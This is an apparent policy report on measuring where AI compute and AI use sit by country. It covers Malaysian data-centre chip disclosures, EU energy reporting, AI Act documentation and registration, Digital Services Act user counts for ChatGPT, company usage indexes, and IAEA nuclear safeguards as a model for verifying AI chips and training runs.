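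Officials would also have to use metered consumption instead of reserved capacity. Data centres were drawing only 54% of the 2,050 megawatts approved for them, according to a parliamentary reply reported in w.media's *Malaysia to penalize data center operators that over-reserve water, electricity*. Johari said on 12 November that an operator that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 will pay for the unused 50 too. The charge should make reservations more realistic, though its purpose is to stop operators from booking power years before they need it.

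The narrower plan creates another mismatch, because the electricity meter covers the whole site but the declaration would leave out chips that are not under US export controls. The operator of a data centre full of Chinese AI chips could report heavy electricity use and no GPUs and still comply with the law.

Electricity data are therefore more useful for disproving a claim about how many GPUs a site is running than for estimating the number. A site that draws 5 megawatts cannot be running 20,000 of the GPUs in the example at full load, because they would need 30 megawatts. The check would be more precise if operators reported each tenant's electricity use, which many colocation companies already measure for billing. Serial numbers and inspections would provide further evidence, but the minister has not said whether the law will require either.

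### Confidential reporting and the 2027 bill

Tan thought the immediate priority was a secure and confidential reporting channel that would let the authorities identify the affected data centres without exposing commercially sensitive information. Without one, operators would have to choose between breaking their promises to customers and ignoring the ministry. But the Straits Times reports that Malaysian officials want the names of Nvidia's customers for records in a "public registry". The industry might accept a registry of companies and sites, but one that listed each tenant's chips would show competitors and thieves where the most valuable machines are.

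The government can contact operators without a law. After the US blacklisting, the trade ministry told the country's investment agency to warn operators against hosting, leasing space to or serving the seven companies, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The agency could send a questionnaire in the same way, though operators could cite their contracts or refuse to answer.

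Chip figures are easier to get from new projects, because the data centre task force must approve them and could ask for the figures first. But the task force approved only 27 projects between February 2025 and October 2026, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). If that count and the ministry's total of 117 use the same definition, about 90 projects won approval before the task force could have set such a condition.

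The Digital Ministry is drafting the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill and expects to bring it to parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wants new rules to require data centre operators to notify the authorities when a flood or other incident interrupts their services, which they are not currently obliged to do. It is not yet certain that the bill will include the trade ministry's chip disclosures or cover tenants as well as operators.

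Malaysian data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale must have US licences by 17 February 2027, almost certainly before any Malaysian disclosure requirement applies. They will therefore probably have to describe those customers to the US government before they have to tell their own.

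## European energy reports from data centres

The European Union already collects the kind of electricity figures that Malaysia plans to require. Data centre operators send them every year to a database run by the European Commission. The reports are meant to track the sites' energy and water use, and they contain almost nothing about AI. But the system is an example of how governments can collect figures from data centres in their own countries and pool them.

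### Which data centres report, and when

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in September 2023, makes operators publish information about their data centres. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what they must also send to the shared database.

Data centres must report to the European database if they have at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is the combined rated power of their servers, storage and network equipment, without cooling. A data centre with only four of Nvidia's GB200 racks, at 120 kilowatts each, would have 480 kilowatts and fall just below the threshold. Germany's own threshold is 300 kilowatts, so it would require a report from that site.

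The operator files a separate report for each site, even if two are in the same country. Besides colocation, the regulation recognises two types of data centre. An enterprise data centre serves only the company that runs it. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator provides customers with the machines as well as the building, as a cloud provider does.

The first reports, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024. Since then, operators have had to report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. A member state can set up a national scheme that collects the reports and passes them on to the European database. Otherwise, operators enter their figures there directly. The operators' association EUDCA warns its members that they also need to know the national requirements, because a country can ask for more than the EU does.

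### What each site reports

| Subject | Figures |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type of data centre, month and year of opening |
| Spare equipment | Backup level of the electrical and cooling systems |
| Space | Total floor area, computer room floor area |
| Energy | Installed IT power, total energy used, energy used by the IT equipment |
| Renewable energy | Total, and the amounts from certificates, purchase contracts and on-site generation |
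| Water and heat | Total water, drinking water, waste heat reused, temperatures, refrigerants, warmth of the local climate |
| Electricity grid | Any services that help to keep the grid stable, battery capacity offered to it |
| Computing capacity | Combined benchmark score of the servers, storage in petabytes |
| Data traffic | Incoming and outgoing bandwidth, volume of data in each direction |

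From these figures the database calculates four ratios. The best known is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used ÷ energy used by the IT equipment

A site that uses 13 gigawatt-hours in a year, including 10 in its IT equipment, has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3, the ratio of total energy to IT energy. The other ratios describe water use, reuse of waste heat and the renewable share of the energy.

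The server capacity field comes closest to measuring compute. Operators add up their servers' scores on SERT, a standard benchmark, and may look up a score by CPU part number. But most of the work in an AI server happens on its GPUs. Consultants who later reviewed the reports thought the field might be too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU-based servers.

### Public totals and confidential site data

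Operators may omit trade secrets from what they publish themselves, but they must still report the figures to the database. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection do not have to publish.

The Commission can see every report, but a member state can see only those from its own territory. If a French company runs data centres in France and Germany, the French authorities cannot see the report for the German site. Tax reports are shared more widely, because each country where a group operates can receive the figures for the whole group.

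The public gets country and EU totals for the number of sites, their size, installed power, energy and water, along with average ratios. The Commission and member states must keep figures for individual sites confidential, and the regulation treats them as commercial information when the public requests documents. The consultants had to sign a confidentiality declaration and received data that omitted company names and located each site only by country.

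Breakdowns by type or size of data centre are published only for categories with at least three sites, but the national totals have no such minimum. Only one Hungarian site reported in the first round, so Hungary's published total of 6.52 gigawatt-hours is that site's energy use. Croatia, Latvia and Malta also had one reporting site each. Anyone who knows which site reported can read its figures from the national total. Country totals for AI compute would have the same weakness, since many countries would have only one or two large clusters.

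### Results of the first round

*Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) analyses the first reports from data centres. The consulting firm EY and two research institutes wrote it for the European Commission, but it does not represent the Commission's official position. By 20 June 2025, nine months after the reporting deadline, they had data on 770 sites. Those sites had 3,739 megawatts of installed IT power and had used 14,088 gigawatt-hours of energy and 6.2 million cubic metres of water. Their average PUE was 1.36.

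| Country | Sites reporting | Estimated number of sites | Installed IT power (megawatts) | Energy used (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 335 | 456 | 947 | 4,609 |
| France | 133 | 264 | 1,311 | 2,417 |
| Netherlands | 85 | 192 | 103 | 575 |
| Finland | 25 | 72 | 220 | 1,091 |
| Ireland | 18 | 123 | 316 | 1,412 |
| Sweden | 7 | 103 | 114 | 636 |
| EU total | 770 | 2,199 | 3,739 | 14,088 |

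Germany, France and the Netherlands supplied 72% of the reports. The analysis contains no data for Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia. Estonia sent figures for three sites, but as ranges that the consultants could not use. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline, and Ireland had trouble setting up its collection system.

The 770 sites are 35% of the estimated total, but this is not a compliance rate, because the estimate relies partly on a voluntary directory and probably includes sites too small to be required to report. About 100 of the 770 were below 500 kilowatts. No country could supply a full count of its data centres, so officials did not know which ones to pursue for missing reports.

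The reports covered a smaller share of energy use than of sites. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that EU data centres used about 68,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. The reported total for 2023 is about a fifth of that. If both this estimate and the estimated number of sites are roughly right, the sites that didn't report used about twice as much energy on average as those that did.

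### Errors in the reported figures

Some of the figures are impossible. The consultants divided each site's energy use by its installed power to find how many hours a year its equipment would have run at full load. Some sites came out above 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year, and others below 50. In all, 183 of the 770 sites (24%) failed this check. The European Commission's assessment rates 76.8% of sites as reliable overall, which must be slightly too high if it means that they passed every check.

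The national totals have similar problems. The Greek sites reported 1.78 megawatts of installed power, which could use at most 15.6 gigawatt-hours in a year, but they reported using 36.9 gigawatt-hours, far more than cooling could account for. The likely reason is that two of the six sites left out their installed power, so the energy total covers more sites than the power total. In the Netherlands, 31 of the 85 sites appear in no size category, probably because they also left out their installed power.

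French sites had the opposite result. At full power all year, their equipment would have used about 11,500 gigawatt-hours, but they reported only 2,417, including cooling. Some of the machines may have been idle. The regulation also lets operators that cannot determine their installed power report the largest load the building can support, which would greatly overstate the installed power of a half-empty data centre.

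Unit errors may also have distorted the averages. The assessment reports an average of 17,075 kilowatts of installed IT power per site, but its EU total works out to about 4,900 kilowatts per site. The Commission's software did not check entries automatically, though the Commission plans to add warnings for implausible values.

The first round of reporting produced these figures even though most of the sites have electricity meters and have paid electricity bills for years. Developers reporting compute, by contrast, would rely on logs that nobody outside the company has ever checked.

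### What the reports reveal about AI

The reports link energy to a municipality, so they identify the host country more precisely than any of the US rules do. But they have no field for the tenant, the chips, the model or the type of work. Suppose two data centres in the same town each have 10 megawatts of IT equipment, and one processes payments for banks while the other runs a chatbot. If they are equally busy and equally well cooled, their energy figures will be the same.

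Two of the other fields, installed power and computer room area, hint at which sites hold AI chips. Dividing power by area shows how densely a site packs its machines. A site with the median power and median floor area in the first round would have about 0.8 kilowatts per square metre. If an AI rack draws 60 kilowatts and takes up 3 square metres, including its share of the aisle, it needs 20 kilowatts per square metre. An official could therefore list the densest sites as likely to hold AI chips. The method would miss AI racks in a large hall of ordinary servers, and 80 sites reported an implausible density or none.

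Data traffic is the other hint that a data centre is training AI models. A training cluster may exchange little data with the outside world for weeks, while a video service sends out enormous amounts. High energy use with low traffic would be consistent with training, but also with scientific simulation. Operators want the Commission to cut the traffic fields, and the consultants suggested reconsidering them because none of the four ratios uses them.

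Because the reports include the names of each site's owner and operator, the Commission could add up the energy use of all the sites that one cloud company runs in each country. This method fails for a developer that rents space, because the operator named in the report is its landlord. Of the reporting sites, 54% offered colocation. The reports also don't show where a model's users live. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers to document a model's energy consumption.

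Adding a field for the number and type of AI chips would be simple in principle, since the reporting calendar, the database and the national offices already exist. The legal basis is more doubtful because the directive is about energy efficiency. A chip count fits that purpose if it helps explain how efficiently a site computes, but less well if the Commission wants to know who can train the largest models.

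### Operators' objections and the Commission's answers

Colocation operators object that they cannot report on machines they do not own. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked the Commission to clarify which data these operators could disclose. As in Malaysia, confidentiality agreements often limit what they can share, and some customers spread their equipment over several providers.

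The regulation makes some concessions to colocation operators. For the first two rounds, those that could not gather the data on servers and storage could report on part of the site and estimate the share of floor space covered. Operators may also extrapolate the capacity of new equipment from a sample that makes up at least 90% of its installed power. To collect the rest, they may set up a system in which customers report to them anonymously. Anonymous reports are enough for energy statistics, but they would omit the tenant's identity, which is what export-control officials most want to know.

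DIGITALEUROPE also wanted operators to report a single, consistent set of information only once. The national schemes partly prevent this, because a company with sites in several countries may have to use several portals and definitions. At a 2025 workshop, 75% of the 71 people who answered a question about the reporting scheme rated it difficult or fairly difficult.

The third dispute is about how the Commission uses the data. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposes minimum performance standards until several reporting rounds have produced a reliable baseline. The errors in the first round support this position. The Commission has nonetheless opened a consultation on such standards, which closes on 14 December 2026, and expects to adopt them in the second quarter of 2027. Operators will have completed at least three rounds by then,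 but the third will only be useful as a baseline if its data are better than those from the first.

### Public labels from 2027

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published a second regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which will give each data centre above the threshold a public label. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to examine it. If neither objected or asked for more time, that period ended in late November.

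According to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026), the database will create the first labels by 15 August 2027 and new ones every year. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that sites will receive grades from A to G. A PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A, and one above 1.9 earns a G. Water use has its own grades. The label also covers renewable and nuclear energy sources, services to the grid and readiness to reuse waste heat. Smaller data centres can take part voluntarily.

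The labels will make selected figures for each site public, which weakens the rule that the public sees only totals. A government that wanted site-level compute reports could cite the labels as evidence that operators can tolerate some publicity. But a competitor would learn much less from a PUE grade than from a list of chips.

The final version of the labels adds indicators for nuclear energy, so operators will have to collect some new figures. When the Commission proposed the labels in March 2026, it had argued that they would place "no additional burden" on operators because they would use data already reported (DLA Piper, *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, 2026).

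The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the draft for ignoring the efficiency of IT equipment. If an operator replaces its chips with ones that do twice the work on the same electricity, neither the PUE nor the grade changes. The label therefore cannot show how much computing a country gets for its electricity, which an energy ministry would want to know when deciding whether to host an AI data centre.

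The Commission also announced in April 2025 that it would propose a Cloud and AI Development Act to speed up data centre construction. If such a law offers faster permits, it could require applicants to report chip figures to get one, as Malaysia's task force could do for new projects.

### A US energy survey stopped in court

In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration used emergency powers to require cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to start again with a period for public comment. A compulsory survey of AI data centres could face the same legal challenge if the agency skipped public comment.

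## European duties to report where AI is used, and companies' own figures

Chip sales and electricity bills show where computing takes place, but not where its users live. EU law imposes three duties that concern use. Developers must document their general-purpose models, companies selling high-risk AI systems must register them, and very large online services must count their users. Only the user count gives a figure for each country, and the EU adopted the law requiring it a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

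### Documentation of general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for models and for the products built on them. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who places such a model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation about it, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models they released earlier.

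The documentation must include the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to Springlex's copy of the law, *Annex 11*. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these requirements into a form. The fields most relevant to compute and deployment are below. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

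| Field | Detail for the AI Office | Detail for national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude only |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours | The same |
| Compute used for inference | FLOP for a benchmark task | The same |
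| Distribution channels | Every method of distribution in the EU market, with the level of access | The same |

None of the information in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is split by country. The form mentions geography only for the training data, which may be "global" or limited to a region. A developer would fill in the compute fields the same way whether it trained its model in Texas or Finland. The form also treats the EU as one market, so a developer that sells only in Germany could describe its distribution channels in the same words as one that sells in all 27 member states.

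The figures would still help an official check a developer's claims. If a developer reports using 200,000 H100 chip-days for a run, the chips could have performed at most about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations at their 16-bit peak (200,000 × 86,400 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴). If the developer also reported 5 × 10²⁵ operations for that run, it would have to explain the difference.

The inference field covers one task, such as generating 100,000 tokens on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, and leaves out how much the public uses the model. If that were known, the field could help estimate the compute needed to serve users. For example, if the task takes 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 5.1 × 10¹² per token, and users in Portugal received a trillion tokens in a year, serving them took about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate would be rough, because compute per token depends on the length of the request and on the machines.

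Companies that build on a model should receive the parts of the form meant for them without having to ask, but those parts leave out the compute and energy figures. Developers update the form, keep old versions until ten years after the model's release, and give the authorities particular items only when the AI Office asks for them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Whoever receives the information must keep it confidential. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information, but they must publish contact details for requests.

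Developers that rent their chips may not know how much energy a training run used. They can enter "N/A" if the compute provider has not given them critical information, but they should say what is missing. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model presents "systemic risk".

### Notification at 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. California's and South Korea's laws use a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶ FLOP.

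The chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 allow a maximum FLOP about equal to the threshold if counted in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice the threshold if counted in 8-bit. The main training phase probably stayed below the threshold, but an official could not be sure from the chip-hours alone.

A developer notifies the Commission once for each model, and the Commission must publish a list of the models that present systemic risk. The list does not show where the models' chips or users are. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold is safe enough to avoid the classification, and the Commission can change the threshold.

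### Registration of high-risk systems

High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Before selling one or putting it into service, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database, according to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024). The provider is the company that markets the system, and it may have built the system on another company's model.

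The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the required information, including the provider's name and address, the system's trade name and purpose, and whether it is still on the market. Point 10 covers "any Member States" where the system "has been placed on the market, put into service or made available". The provider must keep all this up to date.

Point 10 produces a list of countries without quantities. If a company sells recruitment software to one Portuguese firm and 3,000 Spanish firms, its entry lists Portugal and Spain. The database also has no field for the model inside the software, so an official could not use it to find every country where products built on a particular developer's model are on sale.

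Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register, giving their name and address and a link to the provider's entry. A town hall in Seville that used such a system would therefore appear in the database, but a private bank using credit-scoring software would not.

Most of the database will be public, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The copy of Article 49 on ai-act-law.eu includes the list of member states among the restricted items. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the power supply, go into national registers instead.

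### The delay to December 2027, and a deleted field

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It postpones the rules that define high-risk systems, and the requirements for them, to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that must be registered and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

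The duty to register is in a different part of the act, which the amendment does not list among the postponed rules. But a company can hardly register a system as high-risk before the definition of high-risk applies, so the duty will probably have little effect until December 2027. Even then, systems already on the market are covered only if their designs change significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The first lists of countries will therefore not cover many products that Europeans have used for years.

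The amendment also removed a country field. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk, even though the system serves a sensitive purpose, must still register it, but with fewer details. Those details originally included the member states where the system was available. The EU deleted that item and the provider's short explanation of its conclusion to make registration simpler and more proportionate. National authorities can still ask for the provider's full assessment, but they will have to find out by other means whether the system is on sale in their country.

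Most AI products will not appear in the database. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when it was preparing the act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A general chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine, but it does not count as high-risk just because millions use it.

### User counts under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines, except those run by small companies, to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The average covers the previous six months. The Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, as "very large".

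Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, designated services must also publish transparency reports at least twice a year that include their average monthly users in each member state. The rest of each report is mostly about removing illegal content, but this requirement is the closest EU law comes to country-by-country reporting of deployment.

OpenAI first disclosed a figure large enough to matter under the EU's Digital Services Act in October 2025, when it reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. It was not obvious that ChatGPT met the Act's definition of a search engine, because it writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. *Searching for Answers*, a February 2026 article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argued that the purpose of the service should decide the question.

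The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million users (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026), an average for the six months to March 2026 (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). That is 32% above the earlier figure and three and a half times the threshold for designation. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives a total of 28 designated services, and ChatGPT appears to be the first chatbot among them.

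So far OpenAI has had to publish only the EU total. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the company four months, until January 2027, to meet the additional duties. The first transparency report is due within two months after that, so figures for each member state should appear by about the start of March.

It is uncertain whether the national figures for ChatGPT will cover the whole chatbot. The published total covers people who used its search function, so it may leave out someone who only asked it to rewrite an email. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions the designation raises to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

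The number of users is also a poor measure of use. A pensioner who asks one question a month counts as one user, and so does a programmer who works with the chatbot all day. Two countries with a million users each could therefore need very different amounts of compute. The sum of the national figures may also exceed the EU total, since a person who lives in Belgium and works in Luxembourg could be counted in both countries.

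Figures for other developers' AI users will remain unavailable for different reasons. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have had to publish user counts for each member state since their designation in 2023, but those counts do not separate people who read AI answers from people who only look at the links. A chatbot with 30 million EU users is too small for designation. Companies that buy access to a model for their own software are customers of a different service, and their users are not counted as users of ChatGPT's search function.

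The Commission now supervises ChatGPT under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Omnibus gives it powers under the AI Act over AI systems that are, or are embedded in, very large platforms and search engines. However, according to the preamble, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Anyone can still use published user counts, but this limit would make it harder to combine unpublished usage data with a model's documentation.

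| | Model documentation | High-risk registration | Digital Services Act counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models | Providers, and public authorities that use the systems | Very large platforms and search engines |
| To whom | The AI Office, on request; some items to companies that build on the model | An EU database | The public |
| How often | Kept up to date; notification once for each model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Before sale, then kept up to date | At least every six months |
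| What is public | A contact address and the list of models with systemic risk | Most entries | The user counts |
| Split by country | No | Names of member states, without quantities | Number of users in each member state |

### Figures that companies publish voluntarily

Some companies already publish country figures that no law requires. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) drew on a sample of one million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from a week in August 2025. Anthropic assigned conversations to countries and compared each country's share of them with its share of the working-age population:

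usage index = share of Claude conversations ÷ share of people aged 15 to 64

An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. Israel had the highest index, 7.0, followed by Singapore with 4.57. The United States had the largest share of conversations, 21.6%, and an index of 3.62. India had the second-largest share, 7.2%, but an index of 0.27.

India's two figures imply that it has about 27% of the working-age people in the comparison (7.2 ÷ 0.27), although it has less than a fifth of the world's. This is mainly because Anthropic leaves out countries where it does not offer Claude, above all China. The index therefore compares a country with the rest of Anthropic's market, and every country's score would change if that market did.

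Anthropic reported results only for countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample. With 200 conversations, the standard error from chance alone is about 14 conversations, or 7%, so a country's true share could easily be a tenth higher or lower. A legal duty to report could avoid this sampling error by requiring totals from complete logs. It would still need a minimum number of users to protect privacy, because a report on three users in a small country might identify them.

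Anthropic has since published newer editions, so the 2025 values are more useful for showing the method than for showing current use. The index also covers individual subscribers and free users far better than businesses. Anthropic analysed traffic from companies that connect their own software to Claude, but published only global results for it.

OpenAI's research has been less specific about countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) grouped countries by income per head and found that use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest group as in the richest. The study covered consumer accounts but not business plans, and counted more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025.

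Microsoft estimates the share of people in each country who use any company's generative AI. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), it put the figure for the second half of 2025 at 64.0% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 28.3% in the United States, which ranked 24th. Microsoft starts from anonymous data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for population, internet access and its share of devices. The estimates depend more on these adjustments in countries where few people use Windows.

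Israel leads Anthropic's ranking and the United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's, partly because the companies count different things. A heavy user adds many conversations to Anthropic's index but only one person to Microsoft's estimate. An official could not add the two companies' figures together or use one to check the other.

Nobody has to audit such publications, and a company can change its method or stop publishing at any time. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires designated services to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits should make ChatGPT's national counts, though less detailed, more trustworthy than voluntary ones.

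### Masked and misplaced locations

Developers usually infer a user's country from the internet address a request comes from. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the request carries that server's address. People in countries where a chatbot is unavailable have a particular reason to use a VPN.

The resulting errors affect small countries most. If 200,000 people in China reached a chatbot through servers in Singapore, Singapore's user count would rise by the equivalent of nearly 5% of its working-age population. The developer could discard requests from addresses known to belong to VPN services, but then those people would not be counted in any country.

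Ordinary company networks have the same effect. An employee in Porto whose firm sends all its traffic through an office in Frankfurt appears to be in Germany. A developer could use billing addresses instead, but many users pay nothing and may not have one, and a business account may have one address for staff in twenty countries. The Digital Services Act allows some error, since its preamble says that services do not have to track individuals to count them.

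### Business customers and downloaded models

People often use a developer's model through another company, as the Lisbon receptionist did through a German software firm. If that firm had bought access to the model through a cloud provider, the developer might not even see the firm's traffic.

The code of practice does little about this because it doesn't require companies that build on a model to tell its developer how many users they have in each country. Developers who sign the code, however, must answer further questions from those companies, normally within 14 days. One possible solution comes from the abandoned US cloud proposal, which would have required foreign resellers to pass reports on large training runs to the American provider. A similar rule for deployment could require business customers to report tokens by user country once a year. They would probably object that this would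 show a supplier, and sometimes a competitor, where their business is growing.

AI use by software that runs without a person present is even harder to assign to a country. For example, a program on a server in Ireland might send a model thousands of requests overnight to process invoices for a Polish retailer. That use could reasonably be counted in Ireland, Poland or the country of the program's owner, and a reporting rule would have to choose one.

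The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can count downloads but cannot tell from them how much the model is used. One download may supply a service with a million users, and an automated testing system may download the model hundreds of times for tests alone. DeepSeek, for instance, could report on its own chatbot but not on the copies of V3 that other companies run.

The AI Office could learn from the documentation form that a model's weights are in a public repository, but developers do not have to estimate how many people use the copies. Only the companies that run the copies have that information. A cloud provider may be able to tell that a customer is serving a model on a large scale, but usually not which model. Someone running a small model on a laptop leaves no record with any supplier.

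## Nuclear material declarations and proposals for an AI equivalent

For more than fifty years, governments have declared their nuclear material to an international agency, which sends inspectors to check the figures. No tax depends on these figures, so countries only had to agree on what to weigh, how often to report and who may inspect it. Several researchers want a similar system for AI that would cover chips and training runs but not the people who use the models.

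The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, runs the nuclear system, known as safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept checks on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty does not require these checks in the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons, which include the United States and China. All five voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites.

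### How a country accounts for its nuclear material

The operator of a nuclear site, such as a factory that makes reactor fuel, keeps records of its nuclear material. The national nuclear authority compiles these records into reports and sends them to the IAEA. An IAEA guide on the provision of information describes these declarations as the basis of the agency's checks.

Each country divides its sites into "material balance areas". An area can be a whole plant or part of one, as long as the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The US rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require each area's records to include every change in its stock, so that the amount on the books can be worked out at any time.

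The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* lists the types of report. The standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons sets the deadlines.

| Report | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material under safeguards | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Inventory change report | Material that an area received, shipped, produced or lost | 30 days after the end of the month of the change |
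| Physical inventory listing | Every batch found in a stocktake | With the material balance report |
| Material balance report | Opening stock, changes, closing stock and any difference | 30 days after the stocktake |
| Special report | An unusual loss or incident | Without delay |

An IAEA (2017) format gives codes for the type of transaction, the physical and chemical form of the material and the point where the operator measured it, so every country describes its material in the same terms. Countries can add a short note if something needs explaining.

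The central calculation is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 40,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 100,000 and ships 98,000. Its books show 42,000 kilograms, but the stocktake finds 41,990. The 10-kilogram difference may be uranium stuck to the pipes or a slight error in the scales.

To judge whether a loss matters, the IAEA compares it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kilograms in uranium below that level. If a factory is missing 10 kilograms of uranium that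 is 4% uranium-235, the loss contains 0.4 kilograms of uranium-235, about half a percent of a significant quantity.

The IAEA sets its detection deadlines according to how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

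Accounting alone cannot achieve this at the largest plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and counts over 700 declared facilities under IAEA monitoring.

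### Undeclared sites and confidential figures

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. In response, the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, an extra agreement that countries can choose to sign. A country that does so also declares:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material;
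- every building on a nuclear site;
- uranium mines;
- factories that make specified equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and exports of that equipment;
- its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

Countries must submit their first declaration within 180 days, update most of it every year, and report equipment exports every quarter. Inspectors can visit places beyond the usual measuring points with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. Scher and colleagues report that 144 countries allowed such visits as of June 2025.

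The IAEA must protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns, and its staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. It may publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if that country agrees. Other governments normally learn whether the agency found a problem, but don't receive the country's accounts. Tax offices that exchange country-by-country reports, by contrast, receive the figures and draw their own conclusions.

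A similar body for compute could reassure governments that nobody was hiding a large cluster, while keeping each country's capacity confidential from the others. It would be less useful to a ministry that wanted other countries' figures for its own planning.

### Belfield's usage reports and international agency

Belfield (2024) starts at the national level in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. When he wrote, Executive Order 14110 still required companies to tell the US government about their largest data centres and training runs. He suggests that the largest data centres should later also give auditors continuous, anonymised reports on how much they use their chips.

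To detect large undeclared training runs, an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with other work. The auditor learns that a chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects customers' data but limits the evidence. A chip answering chatbot requests could reply as slowly as one training a model.

Belfield expects inspections to follow eventually. Inspectors would compare what they saw with the usage reports and check that nobody had tampered with the chips or any location features on them.

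The second level of his plan is an international AI agency that would align and monitor national systems. Like the IAEA, it would also promote access to the technology. Companies would report to their own governments, which would answer to the agency. Each government would then hold usage data for its own territory, but the agency could compile a table of all countries only if it also required governments to send totals.

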